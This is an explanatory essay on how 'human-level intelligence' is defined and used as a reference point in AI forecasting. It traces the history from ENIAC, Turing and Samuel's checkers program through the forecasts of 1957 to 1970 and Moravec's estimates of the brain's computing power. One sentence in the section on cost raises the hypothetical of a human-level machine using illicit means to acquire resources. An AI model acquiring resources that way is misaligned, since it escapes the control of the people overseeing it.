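# Human-level intelligence as a reference point in AI forecasting

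## What "human level" means in a forecast

"Human level" is the most common reference point in forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). It usually describes a machine that can do roughly everything a person can do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it is not considered human-level, because arithmetic is all it can do. Forecasters use the term to name the event they are predicting and to judge how far off that event is.

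Many other tools are like the calculator. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that Google's search engine has recalled facts better than any single person for at least a decade, yet nobody has called it artificial general intelligence (AGI), the name AI companies mostly use for the human-level machine they hope to build. Machines have outperformed people at some tasks for about eighty years. It is harder to say whether they are close to matching people overall, partly because "matching people" can mean many things.

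### An event and a scale

A forecast needs an event that somebody can later check. Nobody could check "a machine will match people by 2040" until the forecaster had said which people, and at what. Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, has a question about whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence by 2040, to be decided by an exam. A comment under the essay *taboo human level intelligence* quotes the question in full. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to one machine and to three graduate students, one each from physics, mathematics and computer science, all at top-25 research universities. The exam lasts two hours, the interviewers pick questions that favour the students, everyone may use the internet, and a disinterested third party marks the answers blind. The machine has to outscore at least two of the three students. Most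 people would not qualify as the "human" in this question, and even the commenter, a physics graduate of such a university, was not at all confident of passing.

A reference point also supplies a scale, sometimes a very rough one, for the distance left. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, compares the distance from a rock to a mouse with that from a mouse to a human, where distance means the difficulty of building a machine that performs at each point. Other scales are more exact. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving people and machines the same tasks and calculating the percentage of people the machine outperforms. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes measuring software problems by the hours an engineer needs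 to solve them as promising.

None of these scales measures time. A machine that outperforms 60% of adults today might outperform 99% of them next spring or in twenty years, and the percentages alone don't show which. A forecaster who wants a date has to add an assumption about how fast machines will improve.

### The choices inside the phrase

The definition "approximately everything a person can do" comes from AI Impacts (2014), whose page on the term then lists the different things people mean by it. Most of the list concerns tasks and costs. The list doesn't cover which person the machine has to match, a choice that later writers have worried about a good deal.

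*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) opens with a joke about this. A buyer tries out a new human-level AI by asking it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number. It fails at both. The makers explain that most people cannot do these things either, so of course their AI cannot. If the standard is the average person, the makers are within their rights. (The answer is 289,421, as any calculator will show.)

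Writers set the bar for "human level" at very different heights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. The essay concedes that no human does this; the nearest human equivalent would be a large group of top experts combined. *From AGI to ASI* reserves "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. All four bars are comparisons with humans, and the number of years between reaching the lowest and the highest also has to be forecast.

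The ten-year team of experts may use only the technology and learning available in 2010. Genewein and colleagues add this condition because people become more capable as their tools improve, so human performance changes over time. A person with a calculator can multiply 317 by 913 as well as the calculator does. In the extreme case, a group of people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves unstated the "conditions of access and effort", as well as the choice of humans and tasks.

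AI companies differ on which tasks a human-level system must be able to do. In the definitions collected by Fletcher and Khan, OpenAI refers to "most economically valuable work" and Google to "most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft describes a common view on which AI matches people at all tasks. A machine that could do every office job but could not unblock a drain might meet Google's definition and possibly OpenAI's, but not the one Microsoft describes. Requiring AI to match people at every task is probably too strict. AI Impacts gives the example of machines that can do all of a waiter's job, although a few diners still prefer a human waiter. The machines have then failed to replace people at one economically useful skill, but this makes almost no difference. Surveys that ask AI researchers about machines doing "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" deal with such cases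 by telling respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage.

The meaning of "human level" also depends on how well the machine must do each task. Suppose machines replace every hairdresser by offering slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If human level requires work at least as good as a person's, machines could put everyone out of work this way without ever reaching it. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much worse the work can be.

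AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost". A machine that did everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year would meet the first definition but be far too expensive to employ in place of a person. Its arrival would still matter for predictions about how people would react to the news, or whether such a machine would use illicit means to acquire resources. Predictions about changes to the labour market and very fast economic growth depend on AI at human cost. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, thought that the expensive version could plausibly come years before the cheap one, and that people often confuse the two because they have no separate words for them. AI Impacts noted that few applications at the time cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap, but also that an early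 system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive. It drew no firm conclusion about the length of the gap.

Finally, a forecaster has to decide whether the machine must be at least as good as a person at each skill, or only competitive on the whole. An entry titled *Artificial intelligence* on the Effective Altruism Forum calls these the strong and weak senses of human-level AI. The problem with the strong sense is that skills develop at different rates, so the first machine to qualify would already be far better than people at many of them. The weak sense could instead include machines with none of the traits that make people worry or hope about AI. Companies will pay more for some machines than for a person, and AI Impacts notes that if being worth as much as a person were enough, a microscope might count as superhuman.

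Giving each skill a weight and adding up the scores might rescue the weak sense. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that this would work, because for any set of weights, another that is about as reasonable will rank the same machine quite differently. A forecaster can still make the forecast checkable by picking one set and publishing it, though someone who uses other weights need not care whether the forecast comes true.

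These choices are independent, so the number of possible definitions multiplies with each one. Two forecasters could agree about every future AI system and still give dates decades apart, if one means a cheap machine that does office work as well as the median clerk and the other means a machine that beats the best specialist at everything, including physical work such as plumbing.

### People in general, one task, and animals

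Forecasts have leaned on three kinds of comparison, and each asks the forecaster to take something different on trust.

A comparison with people in general is about general ability, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow ability covers one task or a small family of tasks. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a self-driving car cannot submit a legal chess move even with the board in clear view of its camera, and the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. The calculator has *narrow superiority*, which means that it outperforms the best people on one task or a small family of tasks but has no comparable ability elsewhere.

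In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a grid that rates breadth and skill separately. The version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classes the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI and calculator software as a narrow tool that is not AI. Such a grid draws too sharp a line between narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all-or-nothing and propose five degrees of it.

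A machine's performance against people on a single task, such as a game, is much easier to check. But the result predicts something beyond that task only if the task represents a wider ability, and that is easy to misjudge. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes three leading AI researchers who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered that a machine might play well through some simple trick unlike human thought, as a wheel does the work of a leg, but they saw no sign of one.

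Some forecasts use animals as reference points below human level. If machines are now at the level of an insect, and were at the level of something simpler ten years ago, a forecaster can try to estimate when they will reach the level of a mouse and then a person. Some have made this comparison using estimates of the computing power of brains, others by looking at what the animals can do. Animals are also used to define levels above the human one. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes, among many definitions, one on which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. These comparisons assume that mice, people and machines can be ranked from less to more intelligent, which is called the linear model of intelligence. Animals do not fit such a ranking especially well. Bats, in an example that Chilson and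 Schwitzgebel quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, interpret sonar signals better than people do, but nobody concludes that bats are above human level.

### Grades of ability on a single task

Human performance varies even on a single task. The *human range* runs from beginner or low performance to the best human performance, and it can be wide. AI Impacts mentions a sitting of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100, although all of them were presumably good enough at mathematics to enter.

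To place a machine in the range, researchers need a test and some people's results on it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A *human baseline* is the score that a particular group of people got under particular conditions, which researchers compare with an AI system's score. For example, Romero and colleagues report that experts in the field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions. School leavers would have produced a different baseline on the same questions, so a machine that scored 60% could be above or below human level, depending on which group the researchers tested.

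Three grades are enough for a single task: below human, on a par with humans, and above human. Chess is a convenient example because Elo ratings are a good measure of strength and can be used to calculate the expected score between two players. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected share of the score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). This share is half when the ratings are equal and about 10/11 when the player leads by 400 points.

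*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives a range of human ratings from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record. The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at about 800, although AI Impacts could not trace the source of that figure. At that rating, it was on a par with beginners, meaning it would win some games against them and lose others, and below practically everyone else who played. A claim that a program is on a par with humans always has to specify which humans, because a program that is a fair match for a strong club player is still well below a grandmaster.

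The top of the range is hard to place. Many people date superhuman chess from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. But a match is only a handful of games, and AI Impacts notes that the win does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, compared with Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which by the rating formula would give it about 98% of the points against the best human ever rated. That figure is approximate, because programs and people are rated largely in separate pools of games. "Above human" can therefore mean anything from a slight edge to near-certain victory. No machine can be above human in a game that people can play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses.

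Some writers would stop using "human level" for anything broader than a single task. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls human-level intelligence "a sociological comparison" with no well-defined reference point, and *taboo human level intelligence* advises people to avoid the term when they discuss what AI can do and how dangerous it might be. Others want to keep the comparison. Burnell and colleagues regard human capabilities as "a key reference point", and Romero and colleagues find most current comparisons misleading but want to repair them. People have compared machines with humans and animals, and made predictions on that basis, since the first electronic computers. The history of AI forecasting therefore offers a way to test both views, by looking at when such comparisons helped to predict what AI would do and when they misled.

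## 1945 to 1973: fast calculators, first game programs and the forecasts drawn from them

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. During the Second World War the United States Army needed many of them to prepare firing tables, the booklets that told gun crews the firing angle for a given distance. Today in History's *February 15, 1946 ENIAC* mentions a team of 100 people who learned to work out the figures by hand.

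The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build a machine that would do this work faster. The university dedicated that machine, ENIAC, the first large-scale electronic computer, in February 1946. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) compares times for computing the path of a shell that flies for 60 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours. A differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine of the 1930s, took 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, so it could finish before the shell landed. On these figures, ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as the person. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives the human time as 12 hours, which lowers the ratio to 1,440.

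Neither ratio includes preparation time. People set up the early ENIAC by hand with switches and cables, and Weik reports that preparing and checking a new problem took weeks. ENIAC was therefore far better than people at repeating the same kind of calculation many times, which was what the Army wanted, but much less impressive at one needed only once.

The press called ENIAC a "Giant Brain", but its speed did not persuade people that it was generally intelligent. Its operators had to specify every step in advance. The British mathematician Alan Turing thought this was the important difference, suggesting that intelligent behaviour is "a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though only a slight one (Turing, 1950).

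People are also easy to beat at arithmetic. Moravec's *Robots, After All* (2003) describes human calculation as an unnatural skill that uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He estimates that the same neurons, rewired as arithmetic circuits, would outperform a computer running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) about a millionfold. On this view, ENIAC's lead showed how badly suited brains are to long multiplication, but was little evidence of how computers compared with brains at anything else.

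The speed of early computers influenced forecasts. Moravec recalls that the dominant opinion in AI laboratories, formed when one computer did the work of thousands of clerks, was that 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill. Researchers who believed this thought they already had the hardware and lacked only the right program.

### Turing's forecast

Turing held a version of this belief in 1950. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Because he specified the judge, the time allowed and the pass mark, this forecast is easier to check than most later ones. He also forecast, more loosely,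 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", but he did give some numbers. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing favoured the lower end, supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small part of it, and guessed that 10^9 digits would be enough for the game. He saw little need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was programming. Turing could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. (At that rate, sixty people working every day of the year would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.) The calculation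 assumes the fifty years, so it shows only that his date was not absurd.

Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. Rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so a teacher would also give instructions in some symbolic language. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

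Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields" and asked which field to start with. Many people favoured something abstract, such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both. The choice matters for forecasting because a machine that learned English this way would already have some breadth, while a chess machine might have none.

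### How Samuel's checkers program learned

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, faced a similar choice between two approaches. One was a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment, which might in time lead to general-purpose learning machines. Samuel wrote in 1959 that the networks researchers could then build were far too small, compared with the nervous systems of animals, for this to be practical soon. He chose the other approach, a program designed to learn one particular thing, which was much more efficient but required "reprogramming for each new application". He picked checkers (draughts) because its rules are simpler than those of chess.

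The program looked at least three moves ahead in the opening, and further when captures were possible. It gave each position at the end of a line of play a score, and then worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move best for itself and its opponent the move worst for it. The score was a weighted sum:

*S* = *P* + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Here *P* is the advantage in pieces, each *f* is some other feature of the position, and each *w* is the weight the program currently gave that feature. A perfect program would not need this formula, since it could follow every line to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices of move.

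Samuel tried two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, together with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from looking another three moves ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. After storing about 53,000 positions, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice, "definitely not an expert", and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve its middle game significantly.

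His other method, which he called generalization, changed the weights. The program compared its score for a position with the score it reached after playing on and looking ahead again. If the later score was higher, the features that had counted in the program's favour probably deserved more weight, and if it was lower, less. The program also replaced features that seemed not to matter with others from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. For practice it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed about three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically in case it was stuck.

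Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first, but by the third week of games some fairly good amateurs were calling it "tricky but beatable". By the end it had become a "better-than-average player", though it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to beat the person who had programmed it in 8 or 10 hours of play.

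That remarkable result placed the program somewhere in the middle of the human range, but its reputation soon rose much higher. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as "one of the nation's foremost players". Jonathan Schaeffer later wrote a stronger checkers program and used it to check the game. According to his account, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut state championship, which no recognised master had ever won. The game was a draw until Nealey made a beginner's mistake on move 16. The program later blundered too, but Nealey failed to notice.

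Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two players in the world championship match and lost all eight. Samuel admitted in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue to his work, that even players below master strength had learned to lead a later version into positions where it did very badly. He had come to regard its learning as "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method had much merit.

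### The forecasts of 1957 to 1970

The best-known forecasts of the period came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. Simon delivered their joint address, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years, listed in the table below. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the address at length.

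They had some evidence, though they warned that it was thin. Besides the theorem program, they cited one that could learn to tell the figure 0 from the letter A. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors. Another computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several could play rudimentary chess, and one in Illinois composed music that a competent judge had told Simon was "aesthetically interesting".

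Each of the four predictions concerns one field. The address also contains a broader prediction, that machines would handle the whole range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied", but dates this only to "a visible future".

Simon predicted in the 1960s that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can ..." *Herbert A. Simon*, a page on the AI prediction tracking website AGIRecord, credits the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* and dates it to 1965. *This week in The History of AI* credits it to his book *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960. The deadline was therefore either 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either year.

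In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed a still bolder forecast in an article about a robot. It quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky reportedly said later that the magazine had misquoted him, so the quotation is better evidence of what a popular magazine would print in 1970 than of what he believed.

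| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: after five minutes an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine | 1950 | About 2000 | No machine had managed it by 2000 |
| Simon and Newell: a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it" | 1957 | 1967 | Missed by thirty years, counting from the defeat of the champion in 1997 |
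| The same: a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| The same: a computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | 1957 | 1967 | Hard to settle, because the forecast names no critics |
| The same: most theories in psychology will take "the form of computer programs", or of statements about them | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
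| Simon: machines can do "any work a man can do" | 1965, or perhaps 1960 | 1985 or 1980 | Missed |
| Attributed to Minsky, who reportedly denied it: "the general intelligence of an average human being" | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |

The chess forecast was far off when it came due. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the best programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Some people had expected the forecast to fail. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess".

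### From one task to intelligence in general

The forecasters reasoned roughly that people need intelligence to play chess or prove theorems, so machines that had begun to do both had part of what intelligence consists of. At the rate machines were improving, the forecasters expected them to have the rest soon. In 1983 Simon still defended the inference from performing such tasks to having intelligence. Creative Computing (1983) reports him as saying that he would find out whether a person was thinking by setting a problem, and that the same test would do for a computer.

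The argument applies equally well to ENIAC. Computing the path of a shell took a skilled person 20 hours of thought. ENIAC did it in 30 seconds, 2,400 times faster, but nobody took that speed as a measure of how close it was to having a mind. Anyone who treats chess as evidence of progress toward a mind has to explain how chess differs from arithmetic.

ENIAC followed an algorithm, a procedure that is certain to produce the answer. Simon and Newell thought that most practical problems, such as drafting a policy on sick leave, have no such procedure, and that people get through them with heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually help. Their theorem program used heuristics too, and they were also using it to predict how people would behave when solving the same problems. If a machine solves a problem the way a person does, it is reasonable to expect the method to work on other problems that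 people can solve. This argument is much better than one based on the result alone, but it depends on the machine and the person using similar methods. Samuel's program also used heuristics, but he later judged that its improvement came mostly from speed.

A test designed for people can also mislead because a machine may pass it without the other abilities that people who pass usually have. Somebody who learns to play good chess can usually also read a map, follow an argument and know when to apologise, so skill at chess seems to be evidence of general ability. Samuel's program could only play checkers, and he would have had to write a new one for each further task.

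The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the last step, from early progress to eventual success. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon. The man does get closer, but climbing will not get him there, so how fast he climbs has no bearing on when he will arrive. Dreyfus thought AI programs were in this position because they followed explicit rules and searched through possibilities, while people pick out what matters in a situation without checking everything else first. He expected progress to be quick on simplified problems and then to stall.

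Samuel's work partly fits this description. The 1980 epilogue reports that learning by generalization was quick but "soon approached a plateau", and that his next scheme showed real promise before ordinary players found its weaknesses. Work on robots fits it better. The ability to prove theorems brought machines no closer to tidying a table. Moravec describes how 1960s computers with cameras and mechanical arms took hours to find and move a few white blocks, and did it much worse than a toddler.

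The optimists could reply that Dreyfus had shown only that early success *might* lead nowhere. He compared AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon, but in 1965 nobody knew how far away human-level AI was or whether existing methods could reach it. Turing had also warned against concluding what machines can never do from the machines people had seen so far, most of which had very little storage. On chess, at least, events favoured the optimists. Dreyfus, who had been scornful about chess programs, lost a game to one called MacHack in 1967, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

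Both sides were partly right, because the forecasts were of different kinds. The chess prediction extrapolated from weak chess programs to strong ones, and programs did reach the top level, though it took forty years instead of ten. Simon's prediction about all human work extrapolated from a handful of tasks to every other task. This required a reason to think the other tasks were similar, which progress at chess could not provide. Dreyfus's objection undermines the second forecast but turned out to be wrong about the first. It also gives no date, so a forecaster who accepts it should be less confident about when human-level AI will arrive, rather than simply predict a later date.

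### The AI effect

When a machine learns to do something that seemed to require intelligence, people often decide that the task never required intelligence. This is called the AI effect. Its best-known statement, by the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is usually quoted as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

In 1950, Turing observed that describing how a machine might do something clever made little impression on people, because they thought the method, which had to be mechanical, was "really rather base". He compared the mind to an onion. Each time we explain one of the mind's functions in mechanical terms, we say that this part was only a skin and that the real mind must lie further in. He asked whether peeling in this way would ever bring us to the real mind, or only to a last skin with nothing inside it.

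AI researchers tend to complain that the effect is unfair, and sometimes it is. No machine could satisfy a critic who dismisses a result merely because it has a mechanical explanation, since everything a machine does has one. Nor could a machine satisfy a critic who drops each test as soon as a machine passes it and will never name a result that would count.

But there is also a good reason to revise the standard when a machine plays chess well and can do nothing else. People cared about chess largely because they took it as evidence of a wider ability, and such a machine shows that chess is poor evidence of that ability in machines. They can accept this and still grant that the machine plays chess and that chess takes intelligence in people. One sign that a revision is fair, and not an excuse, is that the critic makes a claim a better program could refute, such as that the program cannot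 learn a second game. Forecasters can avoid much of the quarrel by predicting the task itself, as Simon and Newell did with the chess championship, where people could see that the forecast had missed its date without agreeing on what intelligence is.

People stopped regarding checkers as a challenge before any machine had mastered it, which is an odd version of the AI effect. After the win against Nealey, a belief spread that Samuel had solved checkers, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. The University of Alberta page quotes *Omni* magazine as saying in 1979 that computers had become unbeatable at checkers "several years ago". When Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main research funding council in 1992 why it had refused him money to work on the game, the man replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

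## 1948 to 2021: robots and computers ranked by animal brains

Samuel's checkers program could beat him, but it could not cross a room, as almost any animal can. Other researchers of the time tried to build machines that behaved like simple animals, and later researchers used animal brains to estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need.

In 1948 W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, began building small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a shell that closed a switch when it hit something, and two valves that stood in for nerve cells. A tortoise wandered until it found a moderate light, drove towards it, and turned away if the light grew too bright. When its battery ran low, it stopped turning away and drove into the brightly lit hutch that held its charger. A couple of years later Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories,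 built a mouse called Theseus. On its first run through a maze, Theseus found the goal by trial and error, and on its second it went straight there. If Shannon moved a wall, the mouse searched again and learned the new route. The mouse was little more than a magnet on wheels, and its memory was a bank of telephone relays under the floor.

"Animal-like" meant that these machines showed familiar animal behaviour, such as looking for food or learning a path. It did not mean that Theseus was about as capable as a mouse, and neither machine provided a scale for forecasting.

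### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. It seems paradoxical because people judge how hard a task is by how much effort it takes them, and they can recognise a chair without effort.

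Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000. People see and move so well that they do not notice the skill involved. They are bad at abstract thought, so a machine can outdo them at it without being very good. If this is right, the difficulty of building a skill into a machine should be roughly proportional to how long animals have been evolving it.

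In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) pictured human abilities as a landscape and computer power as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

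Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, drew practical advice from the same history. By his estimate, life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and less than half a billion more to get from insects to people. This suggested that sensing and moving were the hardest parts of intelligence to develop, and that reasoning was a fairly small addition. Brooks thought AI researchers had chosen their problems badly by equating intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging". In the 1980s he proposed that they build complete robots at the level of insects and improve them from there.

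Brooks gave his robots no central planner and no detailed map of the world. He built their control systems in layers, each of which connected sensors fairly directly to motors. The bottom layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another might send it to explore. Each layer worked without those above it, so Brooks could test a simple creature before adding to it. One six-legged robot, Genghis, climbed over obstacles and followed people by their body heat. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The approach worked at the level of insects, but nobody extended it layer by layer to a mouse, and in 1993 Brooks himself went straight to a humanoid robot.

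By 2026 Moravec's paradox described some skills well and others badly. Machines had become good at recognising faces, objects and speech during the 2010s, although people do this effortlessly. Four-legged robots walked over rough ground, and driverless taxis carried passengers in several cities. Manual work lagged far behind. Experimental robots could tidy unfamiliar kitchens, but slowly and with mistakes, while language models wrote working software.

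The evolutionary explanation does not fit this record very well. Vision is much older than language, yet machines could label photographs reliably several years before they could write a coherent page. The supply of training examples may explain as much as the age of the skill. The internet has enormous amounts of text and many labelled photographs, but almost no record of what fingers feel as they button a shirt.

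Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that the paradox predicts anything. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the tasks they discuss will tend to show a contrast even if there is no general rule. This seems a fair warning against using the paradox to predict which skill machines will acquire next. But the contrast between chess and housework was real and lasted for decades, and forecasters of the 1960s who ignored it went badly wrong.

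### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computers to work out how much computing power it would take to reach the peaks. He based it on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain and engineers had already written robot vision programs that did a similar job.

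The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. Moravec knew from his own work that a vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. So to match the retina a computer would need:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, then matching all of it would take:

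1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions a second

This is an estimate of the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's work. It comes to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that programmers could imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does without copying each one.

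The calculation has an advantage over methods that count events inside the brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a set of 1998 exchanges, a reader named Paul Hughes suggested that protein structures inside neurons might also compute, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what a whole retina does, so his figure already included any computation inside it.

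Anders Sandberg made a better objection in the same commentary. The retina is unusually regular and highly optimised, and it has to be flat. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. Sandberg also doubted that volume was the right way to scale up. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. From this he mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be too small, when a smaller multiple gives a smaller answer, of 1 million to 10 million MIPS. His separate estimate, based on the number of signals passing between small groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS.

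The estimates from Sandberg's two methods differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and Moravec's figure falls between them. Moravec defended his use of volume by arguing that a given amount of tissue needs the same resources from the body whether it forms one large neuron or two small ones, so natural selection should favor getting as much computing as possible from each unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than average brain tissue, and that he could not tell which.

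### How independent were his checks?

Moravec compared his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain with several other numbers, including memory size, and they seemed to agree. Popular computers had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a 100-million-MIPS computer should have about 100 million megabytes. The brain would hold that much if each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, stored one byte. The one-byte figure was a guess, and the comparison also assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of memory to speed. Moravec himself explained that computers had this ratio because customers wanted machines that worked at a comfortable human pace.

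At 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, a 100-MIPS robot such as Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle, has about the same computing power as a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons. This figure is the human estimate divided by a million, so the match alone is not evidence for the estimate. It would be evidence if a 100-MIPS robot behaved about as well as a fly, but there was no agreed way to tell. One Navlab vehicle steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States in 1995, which no fly could do, but it could not find food, dodge a swatting hand or land on a ceiling. Moravec did notice similarities between insects and simpler machines. Factory robots that followed buried wires got lost when the wire stopped, much as ants do when somebody breaks their scent trail.

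Moravec's most striking check on his estimate of the brain's computing power was the chess machine Deep Blue. It examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so he rated it at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. Moravec counted this as support for his estimate because Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, who might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.

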